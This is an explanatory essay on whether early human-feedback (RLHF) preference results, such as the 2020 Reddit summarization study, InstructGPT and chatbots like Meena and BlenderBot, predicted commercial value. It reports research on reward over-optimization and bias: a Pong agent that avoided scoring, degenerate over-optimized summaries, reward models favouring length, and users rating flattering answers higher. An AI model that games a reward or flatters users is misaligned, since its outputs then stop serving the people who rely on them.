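# Small-scale human-feedback results as leading indicators of commercial value

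## Human-feedback training and what a preference score measures

Human-feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts an AI model using a reward that a second model has learned from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and from about 2019 they applied it to language models that wrote summaries. The method became famous through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, and products of this kind have since earned billions of dollars. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one component of "post-training", the adjustments developers make after a model has learned to predict text.

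Some time before human-feedback training brought in money, human raters had preferred small models trained this way to much larger ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported this result for summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported it for general requests, where raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) to one with 175 billion (175B). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough guide to its size and running cost. In hindsight these results look like early signs of commercial value, but how much an observer could have inferred from them at the time depends on what a rater's preference measures.

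### Why a base model does not answer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Engineers show it passages, usually from the internet, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. After training, software can generate text by repeatedly drawing a probable token from the model and adding it to the passage. The best-known base model of the period was GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and whose largest version has 175B parameters.

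Nothing in that objective sets a request apart from other text. On the web a question may come before an answer, but it may also come before nine more questions on an exam sheet, and a model that has learned the patterns of web pages gives some weight to each possibility. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, took the case of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike's explanation, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), was that the model guesses at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage". Fortune (2022) described another likely outcome for the same request, a run of similar phrases in place of any explanation. Ouyang and colleagues printed a real case. They asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and the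 175B GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. (They picked the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not pick among outputs.)

A language model that responds poorly often already has the knowledge it needs. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, responded to the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

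GPT-3 users learned to put a carefully written prefix, or a few worked examples, before a request so that an answer became the most likely continuation. A base model with such a prefix is called a prompted baseline. It is a fairer comparison than the bare base model, because a competent customer would write the prefix anyway. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes human-feedback training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. The training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, so it had little capacity to teach anything new. On that account, a preference gain mostly reflects easier access to existing abilities, which may still be worth a good deal to a customer without the skill or patience to write prompts.

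### Demonstrations, reward model, reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models in three steps, which Lambert still gives as the basic recipe.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers, the people paid to write or compare outputs, write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the base model further on these demonstrations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by answers, so an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

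Next comes the reward model, which learns to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is an economical way to collect comparisons, because a single ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score r. For a prompt x, an answer a that the labeler preferred and an answer b that the labeler rejected, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

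loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns the score of answer a minus the score of the other answer into a probability that the labeler would choose a. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the labeler chose. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and the other 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks that answer and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other. Engineers average the loss over all pairs, and training moves the scores toward the labelers' choices.

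The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the result. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and a single score is not enough to tell whether an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm with the name proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the reward model standing in for the labelers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm tries to maximize

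r(x, y) − β · log[ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ]

where P is the probability that the current model gives to the answer and P₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it at the start. If the current model has become ten times as likely to write y, it pays a penalty of 2.3 times β. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving.

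Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps answers close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for interpreting the evidence. A reward model learns to imitate some labelers from a limited number of comparisons, and an algorithm that optimizes hard enough against it will find answers that score well but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues observed this over-optimization in their own experiments. A rising reward score is therefore weak evidence of improvement until people have made new comparisons of the outputs.

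### From win rate to score gap

In a preference test, researchers give two models the same prompts and ask labelers which output is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers choose its output over the other model's. It depends on both models, so the same model can have a high win rate against a plain base model and a much lower one against a prompted baseline.

To place many models on one scale, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each contestant a score s and assumes that

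P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) )

The reward model's loss contains the same expression. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to people's choices between short video clips of robots and games. They compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

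Suppose labelers choose model A over model B in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the log-odds gap between the two models' scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Elo points use base-10 logarithms and a factor of 400, so the same result is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) converts between the scales in the same way, counting about 174 Elo points for each unit of reward-model score.

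| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

The conversion from win rate to Elo points is exact, but it rests on assumptions about how people judge. It assumes that a single score per model is enough, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds multiply and A must beat C 90% of the time. Human judges may not follow this pattern, particularly when A and C differ in some respect that comparisons with B did not reveal. The conversion also makes no allowance for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people slip even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the expected win rate could not exceed 95%, and a recorded 75% would imply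 about 78% among the considered answers, or 218 Elo points instead of 191.

Bai and colleagues checked whether reward scores predicted real choices at the rate the formula requires. The match was very good for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Reward models trained on a mix that included comparisons about harmful content were slightly under-confident. They also found that the scores became unreliable as reinforcement learning drove them much higher, another case of over-optimization.

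### What a win rate leaves out

A gap between two preference scores measures how reliably people pick one output over the other, not how much better that output is. A slight advantage that everyone notices, such as a tidier layout, can produce a higher win rate than a large one that most raters miss, such as a correct figure in the middle of a paragraph. Bai and colleagues let raters record how strongly they preferred an answer, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. That is a reasonable way to train a reward model, but a similar rule in an evaluation can exaggerate the winner's lead. If 60 of 100 comparisons are ties and the rest split 30 to 10, the win rate is 75% without the ties and 60% if each side takes half of them.

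A win rate also doesn't show how preferences are distributed among raters. A 75% win rate for model A could mean that every rater usually prefers A but sometimes picks B, or that three in four raters always prefer A and the fourth always prefers B. The difference matters to a seller, because in the second case a quarter of customers would prefer a rival's model B. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were a group of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

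Preference comparisons leave out price. Labelers are paid to choose between two outputs and pay for neither. Even with the same win rate, say 75%, someone who prefers A might pay nothing extra for it if B already does the job, but might pay a lot if B just fails and A just succeeds.

### Four links between a preference and a payment

A leading indicator is an early measurement that moves before an outcome and helps predict it. In economics, the *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project* of The Conference Board, a business research organization, publishes an index whose turning points have historically come before those of the US economy. The Conference Board says the index's timing has been irregular and "false signals" are inevitable. The OECD, the economic organization of mostly wealthy countries, treats its own leading indicators as qualitative information, good for spotting a change of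 direction but poor for estimating its size. Still, these indexes have long records that anyone can check them against. The US Department of Commerce had published the American one for almost 30 years before The Conference Board took it over in 1995. In 2020 nobody had a comparable record for human preferences between language models, so the case for treating them as a leading indicator had to rest on a causal argument.

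That argument has four links: labelers prefer the output, users benefit from it, users return, and someone pays. Each can weaken the signal.

A measured preference may hold only for the prompts, baseline and labeler instructions used in the test, and changing any of them can change the win rate.

A labeler's preference can differ from a user's benefit because the two are different people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. Labelers also miss errors that would matter in use. Bai and colleagues' labelers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although the researchers had told them that lying is not helpful. Users themselves sometimes prefer answers that do them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about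 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones, even though the flattery could impair their judgment. Such answers might still bring people back, so a preference score could predict revenue without tracking benefit.

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set number of days. Companies study it with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what they do. An A/B test is a harder test for an improvement than a labeler's comparison, because users normally see only one answer and are less likely to notice a small flaw without another answer beside it. Early A/B results can also mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. Content quality was one of the exceptions.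 When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Participants also said that the short-run version of a metric can predict its long-run value poorly for new products, which general-purpose text assistants were in 2020.

A change can also improve a proxy measure on average and still worsen the outcome the proxy is meant to predict, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this happens. As a hypothetical example, suppose 900 of 1,000 subscribers would stay whatever happened and 100 are close to cancelling. A change adds ten minutes of weekly use for each of the 900 and removes five for each of the 100. Average use rises by 8.5 minutes,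 but subscriptions fall because some of the 100 cancel.

The person who pays for a model may not be the one who uses it. In January 2022 OpenAI's only commercial product was its API, an interface through which other companies built its models into their own software. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that these customers and their end users may disagree, for instance when a customer wants to maximize the time people spend on its platform. If every developer can use the same training method, competition may also pass much of the gain to buyers through lower prices.

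The correlation weakens with each link in such a chain. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.7, and the two ends had no other connection, the correlation between the research result and the payment would be 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24. An investor could easily mistake a signal that weak for noise.

A preference result from a small model therefore left open whether the gain would hold at larger scale. A bigger base model might follow requests well enough without the training to leave little room for improvement, or it might have more ability for the training to bring out. The result also left open whether a gain at any scale would be worth money to anyone.

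## Learning to summarize from human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

Software that learns by reinforcement may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch and grade. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on a small sample of human comparisons and used it to score everything else. Their labelers compared video clips one or two seconds long, took three to five seconds over each pair, and saw less than 1% of what the software did. After 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were less consistent. On Q*bert, the software never learned to beat the first level from human labels. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no existing scoring rule, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. They estimated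 that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) included a side experiment that bears on later work. When all the comparisons were collected before training instead of throughout it, the agent exploited gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely.

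### A model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers preferred its continuations to the base model's 86% to 88% of the time.

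Summarization was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the trained model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. A 96% win rate is equivalent to a lead of more than 550 Elo points, but it is not a reliable measure of quality here because the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Taking the first three sentences of the text also beat the human-written summaries, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and narrowly beat the trained model.

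Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each system and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, against 8 from a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased badly. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not told them to penalize copying, and copied text is quick to check. Still, they concluded that there was "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and what labelers actually judged. When asked to pick the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for agreement between a researcher and a labeler, 38% and 46%. Random picking would give 25%.

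A high win rate from these labelers was therefore a poor guide to what the researchers wanted, let alone what a customer would want. The follow-up paper reported much lower win rates, which were much better evidence.

### Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues' September 2020 study used Reddit posts whose posters had added a "TL;DR", a summary of one or two sentences. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The posters' summaries, which the paper calls reference summaries, were used to train the supervised models and as the standard of comparison in the main test.

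The researchers first trained base models of 1.3B, 3B, 6.7B and 13B parameters to imitate the reference summaries, then trained the 1.3B and 6.7B models with human feedback. They switched from collecting comparisons continuously to sending labelers large batches, and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far. They also penalized the model for drifting away from the supervised model, which the 2017 experiments did not do. This penalty probably helps explain why batch collection worked when the earlier attempt to collect comparisons in advance had failed.

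Most of the new effort went into the labelers. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. In paid training, new labelers saw which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each of its two summaries seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared the summaries and recorded a preference on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each person's tasks came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare labelers. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

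The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the final evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers, and with one another, about 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because labelers here chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would give 50%. But the gap between labelers and researchers that had spoiled the earlier result was gone.

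Close management of the labelers makes the results less useful for judging market demand. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary, and they trained labelers until they applied that definition reliably. The win rates therefore measure success by OpenAI's standard, whereas a Reddit reader might care more about whether a summary is funny.

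### The main results

Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large (13B in the paper, 12B in OpenAI's own account). The 6.7B feedback model reached 70%. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of its summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the reference summaries. The feedback models scored higher for accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), with the largest improvement in coverage.

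Neither 61% nor 43% compares the two models directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, each win rate gives a log-odds gap between a model and the reference summaries, and subtracting one from the other gives the gap between the models:

ln(0.61 / 0.39) − ln(0.43 / 0.57) = 0.447 − (−0.282) = 0.729

σ(0.729) ≈ 0.67

The implied head-to-head win rate is thus about 67%, or 127 Elo points, in favor of the model with a tenth of the parameters.

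That number depends heavily on the assumption that one score per system is enough. If the only assumption is that each post has a fixed ranking of the three summaries, the feedback model could have beaten the supervised model on anywhere from 18% to 100% of posts and still produced the two published percentages. The minimum is 61 minus 43, the smallest possible share of posts on which the feedback model beats the reference and the supervised model does not. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, because a second test with different texts and a different scale also favored the feedback model.

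### News articles

In a second test, Stiennon and colleagues had the Reddit-trained models summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' initial training data included news, but the data for their supervised training and the human comparisons did not. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| System | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
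| T5, a Google model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B feedback, Reddit only | 175 | 5.25 |
| 1.3B feedback, Reddit only | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B prompted baseline | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit only | 127 | 4.41 |

The 1.3B feedback model again beat larger models, including one five times its size that was prompted with examples of good summaries. The 6.7B feedback model came close to a model of the same size trained on news, and its summaries were little more than half as long. Human-feedback training had apparently taught the models something about summarizing in general. This was some evidence against the worry that the gains would vanish outside the training data, though summarizing news is not very different from summarizing Reddit posts.

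The top row shows that copying an article's first three sentences beat every model. The researchers suspected labeler error, but when they checked, they found the ratings reasonable. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers rated the opening sentences at least three points above the human-written reference. In 13 of those 20, the reference had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites write these highlights for people who have already seen the headline. With length held equal, the opening sentences still scored slightly higher than the reference, at 5.68. A news publisher in 2020 could have used the opening sentences for free, and labelers preferred them to the models' summaries.

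### How much of the gain was length

Longer summaries can cover more, and the feedback models learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary people preferred from the systems that wrote the pair and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the expected win rate at equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7B feedback model's win rate against the reference summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

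"Learning to summarize from human feedback" does not report how much of the headline gap between its 1.3B feedback model and the 13B supervised model came from summary length. If length accounted for a third of the log-odds gap, the gap would shrink from 0.73 to 0.49 and the implied win rate from 67% to 62%. That would still be a striking advantage for a model a tenth the size.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version about three times in four, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it only about two times in three. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) and measured the summaries in the original comparison data. The median length was 32 tokens for chosen summaries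 and 30 for rejected ones. Although the difference was only two tokens, the model trained from these comparisons wrote up to the length limit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers several later findings that training greatly amplified a slight preference for length, and notes that controlling for length substantially changes the ranking of models in public human votes.

In longer answers the problem can be far worse. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7B models on three sets of preferences, covering answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and conversations. They grouped outputs of similar length and found that improvement within these groups made up 2% of the total gain in reward score for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness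 to a target length. Win rates over the supervised model hardly changed, going from 58% to 56% on general questions and from 63% to 64% on conversations.

This does not overturn the 2020 result, for two reasons. Singhal and colleagues used language models to simulate the human judges, and they warned that such judges may favor length themselves. Training for length also did more than lengthen the text. When they generated eight answers with the supervised model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on general questions, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Their models also had far more room to expand. On general questions the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, whereas the Reddit summaries were capped at 48. The 2020 estimate of one third is therefore believable for short summaries but should not be applied to chat.

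Length bias still appears in reward models built after those that first revealed it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some leading reward models now overcorrect and penalize long answers, while an older one still rewards verbosity. Length is the easiest bias to measure, but not the only one. Reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favored jargon and vague statements at rates quite different from those of human judges, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real human votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

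Some of the apparent bias toward longer summaries may reflect what people want. On news articles, where the 6.7B feedback model wrote short summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating about 0.9 points higher. Whether a longer summary is more valuable depends on who is reading it and why, and a labeler paid by the hour is under less time pressure than someone who asked for a summary to save time.

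### The baseline nobody paid for

The supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users typed at the end of their posts, while the feedback models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained, monitored labelers. A fair test of human-feedback training would have compared it with a supervised model trained on good summaries written by the same labelers for the same money. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that such a baseline was prohibitively expensive.

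The omission leaves two explanations for the 61%. Comparisons might be an especially good way to teach a model, or any carefully collected human data might have worked as well. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have the advantage where good demonstrations take great skill or time, since it is easier to recognize a good legal brief than to write one. The argument is sensible, but they did not test it. The distinction mattered less to people thinking about products than to researchers, because either explanation implies that a small model with good human data could beat a large one without it. It did matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the advantage would be hard to copy.

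Within weeks, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *on learning to summarize* (2020) that the people who judged the final models were apparently the same people whose comparisons had trained them. A model trained on certain people's choices should please those people more than a model that was not. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous". The news test doesn't remove the problem, since labelers from the same project rated those summaries too. Using raters from outside the project would have been the obvious check, and it would have cost little compared with the rest of the project.

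The other objection was that the paper combined two ideas, learning a reward model from human choices and using reinforcement learning to optimize it, and the first might account for all of the gain. In an appendix, the researchers tested a method without reinforcement learning, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the best. At the same average reward score, labelers judged these summaries to be about as good as those from reinforcement learning, so the reward model does seem to have been the main source of the gain. But with this method the operator pays for N summaries every time someone asks for one, which can easily cancel the savings from using a small model. Reinforcement learning moves that cost into a single training run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate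 reward model or reinforcement learning, and it matched or improved on the quality of summaries from the older approach.

### Too much optimization, and the bill

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of over-optimization by training a series of models against an earlier reward model, lowering the penalty for drift each time, and asking labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until higher reward scores went with worse summaries. Researchers later fitted formulas to this pattern. In one example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized summary of the post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended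 with an obscene demand for a change of policy. Nostalgebraist noticed that the same rude ending recurred in these samples.

The best summaries had predicted rewards about as high as those of the top 1% of reference summaries. A write-up of the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, concluded that using a very large model does not make it safe to optimize the reward without limit.

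Reinforcement learning on the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days, which comes to about $23,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own, so labor probably cost at least as much as computing. The total was far more than the $61 Atari run of 2017, but a small company could still afford it.

### Extrapolating to 175B

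Readers of the paper in autumn 2020 knew of GPT-3, which had 175B parameters, and could use the paper's results to start estimating what the same training would do to it. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13B parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and measured how often each predicted the labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the model size raised this accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1, so doubling the model size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

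From 6.7B to 175B is log₂(175 / 6.7) ≈ 4.7 doublings. At 1.8 points each, a naive forecast adds 8.5 points of accuracy.

Human agreement limits that forecast. On pairs of summaries written by the 1.3B supervised model, the 6.7B reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. The reward model already predicted a labeler's choice as well as another labeler would. It could still improve somewhat, because every person makes a few odd choices and a good predictor only has to guess the more popular one. A panel of at least three labelers predicted a further labeler's choice 74.4% of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy could not be much lower than 74%.

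The best possible predictor's accuracy also could not be much higher than 80%. Suppose a share q of labelers prefers the more popular summary in every pair. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and an agreement rate of 68.6% gives q ≈ 0.80. If some pairs are easier than others, the same agreement rate implies a lower average q. So the best possible predictor would be right between 74% and 80% of the time, give or take a point or two for sampling error. The naive forecast, 70.8 plus 8.5, is 79.3%, almost at the top of that range. A careful reader should have expected a gain of less than 8.5 points, perhaps half as much.

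Greater size could improve the model that writes the summaries as well as the reward model, and the win rates give a second extrapolation. From 1.3B to 6.7B, which is 2.4 doublings, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 61% to 70%, or 0.40 in log-odds. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate per doubling, a 175B feedback model would win about 84% of comparisons with the reference summaries. But this extrapolates from two points to a model 26 times larger than the bigger one. It also leaves out the comparison the reader most needed, between a 175B feedback model and a 175B model that had only supervised training or a good prompt.

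The later reproduction modestly supports the trend within the range the paper covered. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on the same data, with four random seeds each, and found that both reward-model accuracy and final win rate rose with size. But they used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people, and their largest model was only slightly bigger than the original 6.7B one.

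The forecast also included cost. If compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same reinforcement learning on a 175B model would take about 8,400 GPU-days, or some $600,000 at the price assumed above. An organization able to train GPT-3 could afford that, but a research group deciding whether to try it would want a better reason than the trend in results on Reddit summaries.

### Almost nothing about demand

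The paper gave decent evidence that the benefit of human-feedback training increased as models grew from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters, and that at these sizes it improved a model more than a tenfold increase in parameters would. It gave no direct evidence about 175B models. Only one sentence, in OpenAI's own account, had any bearing on whether anyone would pay. OpenAI wrote that because small models trained with human feedback can beat much larger ones, the procedure is "more cost-effective than simply scaling up" for high-quality models on specific tasks.

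This result concerns the cost of reaching a given quality. Whether it leads to profit depends on the number of customers. Suppose a 13B model generates a summary for a tenth of a cent and a 1.3B model does so for a tenth of that, saving $0.0009 per summary. If labels and training cost $50,000, the developer breaks even after about 56 million summaries. A company with a billion posts to summarize would save $900,000, easily justifying the investment, while one with a million would save $900 and lose nearly all of the $50,000. The experiment doesn't show how many companies of either kind there were, or whether they wanted summaries of this sort.

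No one in the experiment chose to use the summaries, came back for more, or paid for them. The largest topic among the Reddit posts was relationship advice, and people looking for that usually want the whole story. Stiennon and colleagues listed dialogue, translation, question answering, speech and music as tasks the method might apply to, reasoning that people can compare two attempts at any of them. Dialogue was the one with an obvious mass market, but it was also furthest from what they had tested, since a conversation has no reference answer, no 48-token limit and no single agreed idea of quality.

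People inside the project were better placed to judge its commercial value. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalled that the team had polished the result until "it seemed to be production-ready" and that some members then began applying it in production. Moving staff onto a product is stronger evidence of expected demand than a win rate, because it commits staff time. But Christiano's account appeared more than two years later, and readers of the 2020 paper had only the summaries to judge by.

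## Other systems that human raters preferred, 2020 to early 2022

Dialogue was the one task on Stiennon and colleagues' list with an obvious mass market, and human raters had already tested chatbots when the paper came out in September 2020. Google and Facebook had each published one that did well in these tests earlier that year. By January 2022 Google had published a second, and OpenAI had built a book summarizer and a system that answered questions from the web. Judging the commercial value of a preference result required comparing it with these systems, because a high win rate was weak evidence if raters also liked many systems that never earned anything.

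### Chatbots from Google and Facebook

The first of these systems was Google's Meena, a 2.6B-parameter model. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, without any human feedback. Labelers then chatted with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The score is the average of the two percentages. Judging specificity helps prevent a chatbot from scoring well with evasive replies. In a companion test, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

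Meena scored 79%, and people chatting with each other scored 86%. The best of four existing chatbots reached 56%. The lowest score, 31%, went to XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot that was already a live product optimized for long-term engagement. The test was unfair to XiaoIce in some ways, because volunteers shared an account and could not clear its memory between conversations, and the Chinese social network they used was apparently running a reduced version. But neither question measured whether anyone would want to come back, and volunteers who found XiaoIce's replies generic also found empathy and personality in them.

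Three months later, in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) asked labelers a question closer to retention. They were testing Facebook's BlenderBot, which came in sizes of 90 million, 2.7B and 9.4B parameters. Facebook had trained it on Reddit discussions and then, by supervised fine-tuning, on conversations written to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Google had published Meena's conversations but not the model, so labelers read one of those conversations beside one of BlenderBot's and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" They chose the 2.7B BlenderBot 75% of the time, and 65% of the time when asked which speaker sounded more human. *LEGOEval*, a 2021 paper on evaluation software, describes a rerun with 114 judgments in which BlenderBot was chosen 72% of the time on the first question.

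Most of that lead depended on Roller and colleagues' requirement that the model write at least 20 tokens per reply. Without it, the same 2.7B model tied with Meena at 50%. The requirement raised the model's average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, while Meena's averaged 10.4. As with the Reddit summaries, labelers preferred longer text, but here the extra length may have been useful. People wrote longer messages back to the wordier version, which the researchers took as a sign of interest.

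Model size mattered less than the setting. Labelers preferred the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot to Meena, a model about 30 times larger, 61% of the time. They preferred the 2.7B version to Meena 75% of the time and the 9.4B version 67% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 2.7B version should therefore beat the 9.4B version about 60% of the time, and in a direct comparison it won 56%. The 90M model's win over Meena came five months before the summarization paper and involved no reward model.

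Labelers even rated the 2.7B BlenderBot about as good as people, choosing it 49% of the time over conversations between Google employees. Roller and colleagues did not believe they were close to solving conversation. Their test conversations lasted 14 turns and began with "Hi!", so they seldom went deep. The model used only the last 128 tokens as context, overused stock questions such as whether the other person had any hobbies, and would probably have become dull over days or weeks. A short comparison would not reveal that dullness, which would drive away a subscription business's customers.

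LaMDA, Google's next chatbot, came closest to human-feedback training, though it did not use reinforcement learning. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had labelers rate replies as sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and trained the model to predict those ratings. In use, the model generated several candidate replies, discarded any that scored as unsafe and picked the highest-scoring of the rest. It also learned to look up facts with a search tool.

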